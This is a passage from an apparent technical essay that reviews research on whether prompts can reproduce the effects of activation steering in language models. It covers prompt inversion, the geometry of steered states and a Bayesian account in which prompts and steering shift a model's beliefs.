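Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights, using two steering vectors and ten prompts for each. They recovered the original prompts from the unsteered activations, but found no token that matched the steered activations, even at the first position, for any model or prompt. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

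The failure at the first position rules out any prompt that would have to match the steered run from the start, because the activation there depends on only one token and the search covered the whole vocabulary. However, the steered activation at that position is the natural activation plus the scaled steering vector, so when the original token is the nearest match, the gap is exactly the length of the scaled vector.

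SipIt also assumes that the replacement prompt is as long as the original. Someone trying to reproduce a steered persona with text would probably add an instruction before the question, and this test doesn't cover those longer prompts.

### What an exact mismatch rules out

The identity guarantees an exact match for nearly any prompt, and the non-surjectivity theorem rules one out for nearly any perturbation, so we learn little about a particular case from either. The theorem applies even to a steering vector divided by a billion, which would hardly change the model's answers, and to random vectors in untrained models, where steering produces no meaningful behaviour.

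If reproducing an effect required an identical state, no prompt could reproduce even the effect of its own paraphrase. Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that "Answer in French" and "Please answer in French" almost surely produce different states.

The counting argument also depends on exact real numbers. An activation with 2,000 entries stored in 16 bits each has at most 2^32,000 possible values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more 1,900-token prompts than that, so some of them must share an activation. Prompts are then no longer too few to cover the space, though this doesn't show that a prompt can reach a given steered state. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover rounded numbers, though their inversion results were similar for a model with four-bit weights.

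They also leave open whether some prompt comes close to a steered state, which matters more in practice. We could judge closeness by comparing the distance from a steered state to the nearest prompted state with the typical distance between states produced by paraphrases of the same prompt.

Some evidence suggests that the deciding factor is how close a steered state is to natural ones. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers lay in order around a loop, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them. Moving an activation along this curve from one day to another shifted the model's probabilities smoothly through the days in between, whereas moving it in a straight line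 made the probabilities jump between days that aren't neighbours.

The curve is continuous and has uncountably many points, but prompts can produce at most countably many of them. Nearly every state on the curve is therefore unreachable in Mishra and colleagues' sense, yet the model's outputs when steered along it resembled its natural ones.

Distance alone may not settle the matter either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution. This is sometimes harmless, for instance when the change is in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. The paper offers no general way to tell these cases apart.

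### Levels of agreement

Two interventions can match in their internal states, in the output distribution at one token, or in behaviour over many inputs. Identical states at every layer and position guarantee identical outputs, but different states can also produce identical outputs. For example, if the output depends only on the first entry of an activation, then (2, 0) and (2, 5) give the same distribution. Matching distributions at one token also don't guarantee the same behaviour on other inputs.

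In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that models could give similar answers while in very different states. They gave models examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, but shuffled the answers among the examples. They then tried to restore the right answer by changing the activation at the last token.

The reference improvement came from copying in a correct prompt's activations at one layer and every later one. Adding a steering vector at only the first of those layers produced 54% of that improvement in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled prompts' activations. Shrinking the vector to that typical length, or copying in the correct activation at that layer alone, produced less than 2% of the reference improvement.

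This result is stronger than the theorem because the steered states were far from the natural ones, not just different from them. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

Exact agreement is also too strict a test for output distributions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends Nikolaou and colleagues' result to show that two different prompts almost surely give different output probabilities. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues looked for approximate matches instead. They made models favour an animal, had them continue number sequences, and then searched for a system prompt that would make the unmodified model likely to produce the same continuations.

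When a prompt had created a preference for an animal, 18 of 20 searches on Qwen2.5-7B found a prompt that named the animal. The searches were much less reliable when a steering vector had created the preference. In roughly a third of these runs, the candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but the search returned a different one, apparently because a more generic prompt fitted the numbers better. The prompt that best matches a vector on one kind of input may therefore fail to produce the behaviour the vector was meant to cause.

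### Prompts and steering as shifts in belief

A theory can explain how prompts and steering both change a model's behaviour without requiring them to produce identical internal states. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both change the model's belief in a concept, meaning the probability it gives to that concept over the alternative. In this Bayesian account, examples in the prompt add evidence, while steering changes the prior, which is the belief held before any evidence.

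They work with log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when the probability p is 50%. For N examples and steering strength m, their equation is

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the starting belief, a and γ set the effects of steering and examples, and α makes each new example count for less than the one before. They fit all four numbers to the model's answers.

Suppose b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. With no examples or steering, the probability is about 2%. Without steering, it takes 16 examples to reach 50%, because √N must equal 4. With a steering strength of 1, the log odds start at −2, so four examples are enough. With a strength of −1, it takes 36.

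The equation predicts that the probability follows one S-shaped curve as N^(1−α) grows and another as steering gets stronger, and that the two effects add up in log odds. Together, these predictions determine how many examples it takes for the probability to cross 50% at each steering strength.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions about five personas, including a narcissistic one, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, predictions at steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and predicted crossing points correlated at 0.97 with observed ones. For Qwen, Gemma and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the correlations with actual probabilities were 0.97 or 0.98.

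These results are impressive, and the account could have failed. If a steering vector had stopped the model from using its examples, for instance, the effects wouldn't have been additive. But the equation is also an ordinary logistic regression with two inputs, so a good fit supports additivity more than it supports Bayesian inference. The main tests held out steering strengths rather than concepts, so they don't show that we could predict a new persona's curve without fitting it first.

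Bigelow and colleagues report limits to this account. When steering is too strong, the probability returns to about 50%, even with many examples. The equation fits average behaviour better than individual answers, and steering had no clear effect on some models. The account also tracks only one concept at a time, whereas *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering towards sadness changed a model's belief in anger. A prompt and a vector could therefore have the same effect on a model's belief in sadness but different effects on its belief in anger.

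The equation concerns only one number, the model's log odds. Mishra and colleagues object that prompting and steering can't be equivalent, because steering reaches states that no set of examples can produce. The equation can hold even if steering does reach such states, because different states can give the same log odds. If the log odds are a weighted sum of an activation's 2,000 entries, the activation can vary in 1,999 directions without changing them. Sixteen examples without steering and four examples with it can therefore give the same belief from different states.

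The objection has more force against Bigelow and colleagues' stronger claim that they have revealed a common Bayesian mechanism. They acknowledge that how models carry out the inference is an open question. As with the search for an internal optimiser, a good test would change the stored belief and check whether later computation uses the new value.

Shih and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a simpler quantity. They trained language models to track a state through a series of moves, then changed one bit of the state inside the models without altering the text. The models applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. In the first version, a steering vector also produced the target state 64% of the time, but at most about 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that held the bit.
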